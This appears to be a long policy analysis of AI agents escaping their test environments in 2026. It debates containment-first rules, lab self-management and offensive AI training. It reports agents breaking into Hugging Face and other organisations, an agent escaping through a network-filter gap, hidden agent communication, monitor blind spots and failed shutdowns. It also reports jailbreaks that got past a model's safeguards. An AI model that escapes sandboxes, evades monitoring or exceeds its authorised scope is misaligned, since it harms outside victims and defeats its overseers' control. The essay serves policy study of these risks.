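The outsiders may also be poorly equipped to respond. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the attack, because both companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity. It used a Chinese model instead, according to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). That is also a reason to worry about restricting these models too much. Opponents of a containment-first rule can also argue that the harm was small, or that labs could compensate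 the victims, but none of these arguments changes the fact that the victims did not consent.

### Whether waiting is cheaper than an escape

The weakest premise is that the benefit of waiting exceeds its cost. To estimate the benefit, multiply the reduction in the chance of a serious escape by the loss such an escape would cause. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an escape by one percentage point. An escape would then have to cause more than $5 billion in damage to justify the delay.

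The July breach probably did far less damage than that, so the premise depends on a worse escape in future. The newsletter essay *Look at Them, Dancing* argues that the harm so far looks tiny beside the benefits of AI, but that the incidents suggest large, well-resourced organisations can't contain their own models. The essay adds that if this is still true when models become skilled in dangerous areas of biology, the damage could be much greater. Nobody knows *p* or *L* for such an escape.

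*D* depends on what the lab is waiting for. Staff can quickly check whether a supposedly offline machine has an internet connection, and doing so would probably have prevented the Irregular cases. Rebuilding a research network takes longer and costs more. OpenAI says its work after July came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The premise is therefore nearly certain for basic checks and debatable for the most expensive forms of isolation.

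The lab bears much of the burden of a delay, although defenders who want the model also have to wait. If a model escapes, much of the harm falls on outsiders. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that labs have a strong incentive to go without security controls unless their competitors have them too. Biderman expects companies not to spend the money "until they're forced to". So a lab's decision not to wait is weak evidence that waiting would do society more harm than good.

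If the launch date stays fixed, a delay can also reduce the time that independent evaluators get with a model before launch. According to Axios, that time has shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days, so a lab that took an extra week to secure its environment could leave them no time.

### What a lab would have to show

No lab can prove that an escape is impossible, but Siddik proposes more achievable precautions. Before a run, testers would write down its objective and scope, list every tool, credential and network route available to the agent, and test those routes. They would also record network traffic and the agent's actions, and decide in advance who can pause the run and who must notify others.

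A written safety case may not be enough. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filtering. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two assumptions from OpenAI's safety case: the live internet was out of the model's reach, and monitoring would catch any attempt that got through. Monitoring flagged the run within 15 minutes, but it had underrated some other internet requests. The automatic stop also failed, and staff ended the run by hand roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

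Clear assumptions made this failure easier to diagnose, but a rule requiring labs to secure the test environment first would need evidence that those assumptions were true. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could inspect sandboxes before an incident rather than after it.

### How far the supporters go

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, an independent organisation that evaluates the cybersecurity of AI models. He told AFP that developers don't know how to control these models reliably, and that the problem will get harder as models get better at hiding their behaviour. In those remarks, he didn't set a condition for testing or call for a halt.

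Jessica Ji of Georgetown wants more aggressive sandboxing. She told Gold that this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there instead of running tests in the cloud. She also wants staff to be able to cut a model's network access manually. Her colleague Andrew Lohn thinks test sites need to be treated like biocontainment labs, but he also says it is important to keep testing with lower guardrails to learn what future models will be able to do.

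Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for evaluating frontier cyber capabilities, told the podcast ChinaTalk that basic, known security practices would have stopped these incidents. He blames time pressure and a culture like that of a graduate-student computer lab. Saxe thinks an industry-wide pause would be good in a world that coordinated better, but he doesn't expect one. He wants labs to apply the safety research they already have, with some regulation where commercial pressure isn't enough. His account supports the case for securing test environments first because it suggests that better containment was available, but he isn't asking labs to stop until they have it.

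Some commentators go further and put the burden of proof on labs. The journalist Ezra Klein argues that labs should have to show that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it. Zinner applies the same demand to a lab that wants to restart after a containment failure. Klein's argument doesn't directly cover ordinary hacking tests.

Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). His criticism supports stopping when a warning arrives, which is easier to defend than delaying every test. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to shut their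 systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. Neither requirement would make developers secure a test environment before using it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes close to a containment-first rule because it pledges to halt development of a model at the Critical level. After the July breach, critics asked why OpenAI had not already stopped. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the research model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute.

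The pledge also has a gap, because OpenAI can resume development once it has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it has not built them. OpenAI went further in practice in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

### Waiting for a standard, or stopping altogether

People who accept every premise of this argument can still disagree about what labs should do. One view is that labs should wait to train and test models for hacking until their environments meet a standard. Another is that they should stop altogether, because no environment will be good enough.

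Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban the development of "superintelligent" AI, and to pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Their plan covers much more than hacking tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt that waiting would work. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he writes that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" if models keep improving. He says developers would have to fix the training that produces this behaviour, and that they don't know how. The September escape gives his argument some support. OpenAI's training had already penalised that kind of behaviour correctly, according to Zinner, and the model did it anyway. OpenAI decided to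 start a new run without that model.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, told Klein he expected the labs to regard containment as a solvable engineering problem. But he also said that if they concluded they could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down." Huang therefore disagrees with the pessimists mainly about whether adequate containment is possible.

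Judging by the 2026 record, the case for waiting is stronger for now. Irregular's customers needed a working disconnection, and OpenAI needed to remove an exposed service that thousands of agents shared, neither of which required a scientific breakthrough. But Saxe limits his optimism to today's models, or perhaps those of three months earlier, and expects the necessary methods to change within a year. The September escape also came after two months of repairs at the lab with the most reason to be careful. If the security standard has to rise as fast as the models' hacking ability, a rule requiring labs to wait could become a ban in practice.

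### Biosafety labs and malware labs

Gold writes that experiments with dangerous viruses are strictly regulated, but no such rules exist for preventing AI agents from escaping. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen satirizes this contrast by retelling the AI incidents as a series of virus leaks from competing labs. She notes that real virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international regulators.

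The comparison with virology holds on the points that matter most to the case for containment first. An accident in either field can harm outsiders, and good intentions don't make the work less dangerous. Virologists also choose a level of containment before they start, based on the pathogen and what they plan to do with it.

The comparison fails in ways that help each side. A virus doesn't look for a way out of the building, whereas OpenAI's agents investigated the network and told each other what they found. On the other hand, staff can pause a model and inspect a record of what it did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its own runs, but an escaped virus can spread without the lab.

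Biosafety practices have not eliminated accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as persistent and frequent, though usually of lower consequence. The biosafety precedent therefore supports a rule that makes escapes rarer and less harmful, but not one that stops research until labs are certain nothing can leak.

Malware-analysis labs are a closer technical parallel, and strict isolation of dangerous code is established practice there. Analysts run hostile programs on isolated, disposable machines to see what they do, and they don't need to prove that a program can break out before isolating it. Keirstead, a security practitioner, told The Stack that high-security tests normally place sandboxes behind a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. He also thought that OpenAI's agents should have had to request software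 from outside operators, who would put it in a read-only location.

But most malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, whereas a model can try a new approach when the first one fails. An analyst can also often study a malware sample on one machine, while Saxe says that training a model on tasks lasting several days takes thousands or tens of thousands of copies working in parallel. Those tasks increasingly resemble real work, which often involves downloading software. The malware-lab precedent is therefore more useful for a short hacking test than for a long training run, where isolation may remove something the training needs.

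### Choosing containment before measuring ability

Critics can object that a containment-first rule is circular. A lab doesn't know how much containment a model needs until it has tested how well the model hacks, but under the rule it can't run that test until it has enough containment.

However, the lab does know something about a model's hacking ability beforehand. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. People were surprised that the models chose to do it. A lab could assume that the trend in hacking ability will continue and build its test environment for the next model instead of the last one. It should add a generous margin, because forecasts can be too low, as AISI's was for Zero Energy.

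The lab can also work in stages, starting with a smaller model or an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and giving the model more freedom only if the containment holds. OpenAI's smaller runs in August followed this approach. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois argues that one assessment at the start is not enough even for a single task, because an agent can acquire new capabilities as it works. Staff should reassess after each change what the agent can do, which tools it can use and whether the task should continue.

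A brief test of one small model might still have missed both the effect of long runs and the cooperation between agents that drove the July attack, so the stages would have to increase run length and the number of agents as well as model size.

Staff can also test the environment separately. OpenAI is investing in automated tests that use its existing models to attack its isolation barriers. Passing such a test is useful evidence that the barriers work, but it doesn't prove they would hold against a stronger model. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July.

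These replies answer the charge of circularity as long as the rule requires a cautious estimate of a new model's ability and a safety margin, rather than exact knowledge of that ability in advance.

### Hacking skill and coding skill

Another objection is that labs have no separate hacking training to postpone. If a model learns to hack by learning to write and repair software, a lab can't delay its hacking skills without delaying its software skills too.

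OpenAI's August account doesn't address this question directly, but some of its evidence supports the objection. The agent that copied a software library exploited an unknown flaw to do so, although its assignment was ordinary programming that didn't call for hacking. The agent in the September escape was trying to identify the author of a blog post, which didn't call for hacking either.

Hacking ability may still be partly separable from a model's other skills. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber as a specialised model, which suggests that labs can strengthen or unlock the skill with additional work. More importantly, the objection applies mainly to training. A lab can postpone a hacking evaluation with safeguards off, regardless of how the model acquired its ability.

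For training, supporters can base the rule on a model's measured ability and access instead of the training's purpose. Strict containment would then apply whenever a sufficiently capable model had tools and a possible route to other systems, even if its task was unrelated to hacking, such as filling in a spreadsheet. OpenAI now has a similar rule for monitoring, which requires it to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations with tools. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on capability, according to Reuters.

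People will still argue over the threshold. Nolan reports that in February critics accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards against misbehaviour for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could.

Such a rule would also cover a large share of a frontier lab's ordinary training, so it would be far more disruptive than postponing a few hacking tests. Labs could reduce the disruption by allowing lighter containment when an agent has no network access and no shared services to attack. But Saxe expects pressure for more realistic tasks, which tend to need more access, and labs would have to delay runs that use them.

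## The case for letting labs manage the risk as they go

The alternative to waiting is to let labs repair their containment while they continue training and testing. When something fails, the lab stops the affected runs, fixes the fault, and restarts once it decides for itself that the fix is good enough.

The failures of 2026 involved things like an unnoticed internet connection or an exposed server, which engineers know how to fix. The labs built these systems and know them better than any inspector could. They published accounts of what went wrong and stopped work without a regulator ordering them to. The known damage was small. A lab can only learn whether a sandbox will hold a capable model by testing it against capable models, so stopping all work would also stop the lab from learning about containment.

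Supporters' argument requires only that the labs learn from small failures fast enough to prevent large ones, even if they were not careful in 2026.

### Huang's version

Jensen Huang of Nvidia made this case at length in his September interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in the Hugging Face breach. One was containment, since the agents should have been better isolated. The other was alignment, by which he means making clear to a model which shortcuts to its goal it mustn't take. Huang thinks a company should find the cause of a failure, fix it and improve its process, which Zinner quotes him calling "as simple as engineering".

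Huang's most specific proposal was that labs should spend far more on verification, meaning checks that a product works as intended. He said Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and the rest into design, while most labs put about 80 per cent into capability. He expects the labs' ratio to flip, and he wouldn't be surprised if the extra testing meant that developing a model took ten times as much computing power. Nvidia would sell much of that computing power, so Huang has an interest in the proposal, but he may still be right that labs check too little. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring, which is only one kind of verification, added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models, far less than a tenfold increase.

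Huang's comparison with chips only partly supports his case. A chipmaker does much of its checking before manufacture because it can't easily repair a chip afterwards, which is closer to securing the test environment first than to fixing it along the way. His main rule, that a company shouldn't ship a product it can't control, also concerns release, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the July attack. He would shut the labs down if nobody could contain their experiments, but he lets the labs decide whether they have reached that point.

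In October Huang went further, saying that society should accept no cybersecurity incidents caused by AI and that better containment and monitoring could have prevented all of those so far (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). He compared the incidents to the security problems of the early web, when visiting a site could infect a computer until browsers began running websites in isolation. That precedent is encouraging because people kept using the web while engineers solved the problem. But OpenAI's Astra had already escaped a browser's sandbox in a company test, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Isolation that protects people from most malicious websites may not be enough to contain a model that is good at hacking.

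It is also hard for labs to learn from incidents under a standard that allows none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken a position that fits self-management better, telling Vanity Fair that the world may have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for much larger benefits. He was talking about AI in general, including misuse and scams, not specifically about escapes from tests.

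### What the labs and the White House want

The labs manage their own containment, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't argue that this is enough. OpenAI has asked for mandatory safety requirements. Mint reported that its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "by no means sufficient" given how fast models were improving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

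Meta's position is closer to Huang's. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's delay of its own model as an example of a company acting on its own. The White House also prefers to leave the labs in charge. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary.

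Huang told CBS News that governments could police AI with existing laws and shouldn't add new ones until somebody identifies a gap, Whiteside recounts in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*.

### What the labs stopped, and why they restarted

The best evidence for trusting the labs is that they have stopped work at their own expense. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI's pauses overlapped:

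| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | A more restricted way of running code, which returned fairly quickly | Checked each type of work separately |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that did | Moved work into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research |
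| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations; other research; customer products | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments; extended monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to study model behaviour and check safeguards | Added requirements for the training environment |
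| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use with its most capable models | Attacks by AI agents on isolated copies of its own systems | Repaired the weaknesses they found; improved monitoring and shutdown |

These pauses were expensive, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the total. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing used to investigate the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time and research delays. The monitoring will keep costing money for as long as OpenAI uses it.

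The two-week pause covered only models intended for release, so it would not have covered the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, although the earlier halt in the research clusters presumably did. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's hacking ability gave the company a second reason to act.

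The restart on 28 August looks premature in hindsight, because another OpenAI model got out of its training environment on 20 September. OpenAI had better evidence for the second restart. It had teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, look for ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no easy way onto the internet that would also let agents hide their activity from its monitors.

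That carefully limited claim allows for a difficult escape route that the monitors would miss, and for an easy one that they would catch. Catching an escape is useful only if the run then stops, and in September the automatic stop failed. OpenAI says it has since improved its shutdown systems, but it did not announce the restart until 23 October, after the models had been training for three weeks, so outsiders could not question its reasons beforehand.

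OpenAI also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September cited by Reuters. The report said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a lab will sometimes hold back a product despite commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about containment, because a lab can cancel a launch and still run the model internally. The interruption to the product line was also brief, since AISI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

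Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, before it had identified any of its own cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it paused the work it thought most dangerous and let other training continue.

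### Engineering faults and their remedies

Each failure had an identifiable cause, and engineers knew a remedy for most of them. Even the September escape began with a configuration mistake, which OpenAI addressed by adding two independent layers of blocking. Someone who shares Huang's view could reasonably say the process was working.

But the repairs after July dealt mainly with weaknesses OpenAI knew about. It reduced outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI's agents later attacked the services that still had limited internet access, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one. Many of these vulnerabilities were presumably already there on 28 August, when OpenAI judged the environment good enough for its largest run.

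OpenAI can reply that it found these weaknesses itself and fixed them. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company also said that large-scale attacks on its own defences are now part of the safety cases it uses to approve frontier training and evaluation. This is an improvement, but it brings OpenAI much closer to the containment-first position, and the main remaining difference is that OpenAI still judges the evidence itself.

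Alignment, the second of Huang's engineering problems, is harder to fix. A lab can close a network connection and check that it is closed, but OpenAI had no comparable way to repair the model that escaped in September, so it abandoned that model.

### How well the labs know their own systems

In late July, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Outsiders could hardly have done this, because it required knowing what each workload did, which services it needed and what would break without them.

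But this knowledge didn't prevent the breach. OpenAI kept going despite several warnings in May and June. It also misjudged where the danger was. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The July attack came from evaluations that this monitoring didn't cover.

The labs also couldn't count on victims to tell them when something had gone wrong. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed, and Anthropic took months to find its earliest case. A policy of fixing faults as they appear can't fix a fault that neither the lab nor the victim notices.

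Outside reviewers have sometimes found problems that a lab had missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

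The labs are probably the right ones to make the repairs, but their record in 2026 gives much less reason to trust them to judge whether a repair is sufficient.

### Who disclosed what

Anthropic has the best record on disclosure. It searched for and published failures that apparently nobody else knew about, and later corrected its own explanation in a way that made its model look worse. It could probably have said nothing without consequences.

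OpenAI's record is more mixed. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI announced the connection, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, saying the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was mainly publicity and only secondarily an admission.

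OpenAI replied that it would publish a full technical report when its review was complete. It published the report five weeks after the first announcement, after bringing in outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. The report included much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, such as the decision in June to let the run continue, so Hutchins's criticism fits the first announcement better than what followed. OpenAI also made its concerns about Astra public in August, the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

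Other companies were less forthcoming. Meta's case became public through the press. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, Google confirmed a report in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies earlier in the year. A policy that relies on labs to disclose their failures has to work for the less open companies as well as Anthropic.

### How limited the harm was

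Nobody has reported anything close to a catastrophe. The break-ins mostly resulted in stolen credentials, copied data and lost time, and several of the AISI agents' attempts failed. If labs learn from these mistakes how to contain much stronger models, the harm was fairly small for what they learned, though some of it fell on outsiders.

But the known harm depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked, and the search was unfinished when people argued in the summer that the harm was limited. The Tribune and The Indian Express both reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Some of that activity may have been trivial, and a notification doesn't mean that an agent broke in. Still, the number is far larger than the handful of victims in OpenAI's August account.

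Luck and other people's caution also helped limit the harm. AISI's agents might have got malicious code into a public project if a volunteer had been less careful. The small losses in 2026 are somewhat reassuring about models of that generation, but they are weak evidence of how much harm a more capable model would do if it escaped in the same way.

### Learning from capable models

The claim that containment improves only through testing against capable models has the most support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day before the company announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, describes a model trained to work for long periods. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and worked on the model's alignment. It then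 restored limited internal access, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). A lab that had waited for complete confidence before using the model might never have discovered what its tests were missing.

The autumn attacks on OpenAI's own defences are a stronger example. The agents found zero-days, ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways for agents to communicate. Brockman said these tools had made OpenAI far more secure than its staff could have made it unassisted. People outside the company benefited too, because the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. Its developers had fixed the underlying bug in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they released a version with the fix only after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

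However, OpenAI found these weaknesses during a pause, using models it already had, so this evidence doesn't show that ordinary training has to continue in the meantime. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure. Someone who wants containment secured first could endorse this work and ask labs to do it before the next large run.

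That reply also has a limit, because a lab can test a new environment only with the models it has, and the next model may find a weakness they couldn't. At some point someone has to run the stronger model in the environment and watch it. The argument for learning by doing therefore supports small, closely watched trials of a new model much better than it supports running tens of thousands of unmonitored agents, as OpenAI did in July.

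### Competition

A lab that manages its own risk decides how much speed to give up for safety while its competitors make the same decision. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter warning that competition makes it very hard for any one lab to slow down alone. When Klein raised this argument, Huang rejected it, saying that the labs are "companies with agency" and that nobody is forcing them to launch untested products.

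Huang is right that a lab can stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, but the employees' point is about what stopping costs. In the earlier example, a $50 million delay was worthwhile for society if an escape would cause more than $5 billion in damage. If the lab would bear only a fifth of the damage, the delay is worthwhile for the lab only if an escape would cause more than $25 billion. If the delay also loses the lab $50 million of business to a rival, that threshold rises to $50 billion. Most of the lost business is the rival's gain, so it gives society little reason to skip the delay. A lab acting rationally in its own interest can therefore delay less often than would be best for society.

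Huang's best answer to this is legal liability. He told Klein that companies could be civilly and possibly criminally liable for the damage they cause. If labs expected to pay for all of it, their interests would be closer to everyone else's. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face would probably have sought damages from OpenAI if Nvidia, which has since bought it, had already owned it in July. But a volunteer software maintainer is much less likely to sue. Criminal liability is also uncertain. Hutchins pointed out that it depends on whether somebody *knowingly* hacked a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. And no lab could fully compensate the victims of a large enough disaster.

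Labs could instead agree to slow down together, so that none of them falls behind. Several have tried, and they now face an antitrust lawsuit alleging that their plans are self-serving. Huang is also suspicious of such plans. He told Klein he had never before seen chief executives want exemptions from antitrust or product liability law to slow down.

Competition has already changed at least one lab's promises. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still halted risky work in July after something had gone wrong. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, less than a month after the first warning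 about the model. The delay may have been short because the work went quickly. But the pauses so far have lasted days or weeks, and no lab has yet had to choose between making months of repairs and staying ahead of a competitor.

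## The case for building offensive capability without delay

A lab that pauses may lose business to a competitor, but some researchers worry more that defenders will fall behind attackers. They think the people who protect software need models that can hack, and need them before criminals and hostile states have equally good ones. Every week a lab spends strengthening its sandbox, they argue, could leave hospitals and banks exposed to flaws that the next model would have found.

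### Why an attacker can afford to fail

The fullest version of this argument comes from Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper that researchers in Australia, the United States and Singapore published in February. They start from economics. A tailored attack used to take weeks or months of expert work, so attackers saved it for valuable targets, and everybody else faced mostly generic automated attacks. An agent costs very little to run against one more target. An attack pays when

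*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker gains from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a small firm's data is worth $2,000 to a criminal. An expert whose time costs $10,000 would lose money even if the attack were certain to work. An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds once in 100 tries spends $500 for each success. Run against 10,000 such firms, it would make a profit of $150,000 while failing 99 per cent of the time.

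Zhuo and colleagues' other main premise is that safeguards on models won't prevent AI-driven attacks. Filtered training data, refusals and classifiers mostly help while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can retrain it until it stops refusing. They conclude that these attacks are inevitable, and that defenders can predict them only by building agents that attack.

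The paper's evidence was rather thin in February. The best agents it listed solved 55 per cent of one set of capture-the-flag puzzles but only 12.5 per cent of the tasks on a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, and it described trained agents that discover zero-days as "underexplored". Since then Astra has found zero-days and solved Zero Energy, so models have moved in the direction the paper predicted. Attackers have too, and The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. But skilled people would have attacked such large targets anyway, so these attacks don't confirm the paper's prediction of cheap attacks on thousands of small targets.

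### What the position paper asks for

Zhuo and colleagues want benchmarks that cover a whole attack, including stages that existing tests leave out, such as chaining exploits. They also want developers to train agents specifically to hack, instead of steering general models through expert-written steps. Cyber ranges suit this training because a computer can score each attempt.

Under the third proposal, developers would grade each version of an agent by its measured hacking ability and use the grade to decide where it could run. The strongest agents would stay inside audited cyber ranges with "strict network isolation", only the permissions they need, and logs that reveal any tampering. Developers would use what these agents found to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release those.

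The paper is much more cautious than its title. It treats building the ranges as a foundational security requirement. The agents would also train in the ranges, so a lab that followed the paper would need the closed environment before it had the agent. The paper offers no support for running thousands of agents on a network with a route to the internet, as OpenAI did in July. Tests in closed ranges can also reveal a lot. AISI ran every Zero Energy attempt with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

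### Schneier's argument against control

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who writes the blog Schneier on Security, argued in July that attempts to control these models are futile and that policy should turn to defence. He pointed out that an agent's performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so a cheap model with a sophisticated scaffold can match a frontier model with a simple one. He said the Czech company Aisle had used this approach to reproduce Claude Mythos Preview's results at finding vulnerabilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had also just released Kimi K3, an open model that he considered a rival to the best American ones. He put any remaining American lead at a few months.

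Schneier concludes that access limits, export controls, refusals, kill switches and research pauses will all fail, because most of them apply only in one country or only to models that a company hosts. They also hamper defenders. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't use American frontier models during the July attack. Schneier expects newer models to attack software that older models wrote, so defenders will need the most capable models. He wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking skills.

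This is a good argument against relying on restrictions to keep hacking ability from attackers, but a much weaker one against keeping tests contained, which Schneier doesn't list among the futile measures. A secure sandbox stops a lab's own agents from reaching outsiders, even if every other developer ignores the problem. Schneier also called OpenAI's breach a "major security failure".

Schneier says that nobody can enable defence without also enabling attack, whereas the position paper by Zhuo and colleagues relies on agents that only repair software. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that both kinds of work often use the same knowledge and techniques, which supports Schneier's view. An agent has to understand a flaw to repair it. Even so, a model trained only to repair software might be considerably worse at carrying out a long attack, so the paper's proposal could still reduce the risk.

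### Early access for vetted defenders

The labs' answer is to give selected defenders access to models that can hack before everyone else. OpenAI announced plans for tiered access in December 2025, arguing that defenders are often outnumbered and short of resources. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations that secure critical software, under its Project Glasswing programme.

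*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), says the aim was to give those organisations a head start. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that attackers had access to comparable models. The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic is describing a competitor's product, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the testing firm Irregular saw no refusals on its offensive tasks.

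Anthropic widened its programme in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers of access. The Defense tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, so a company in Hugging Face's position could now apply in advance. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on systems and is open only to organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

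If a lab gives defenders a model before its public launch, when they get it depends less on the launch date. A lab that spends two extra weeks securing its test environment can make up some of that delay by giving defenders the model sooner after testing ends.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released more than 9,300 patches, and that the partner figures came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true number of vulnerabilities is at least five times higher.

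If each patch fixed one flaw, developers had fixed about 7 per cent of the flaws the models found. That is still thousands of repairs and the best available evidence that early access helps defenders. But Anthropic compiled the figures from a survey of its own partners.

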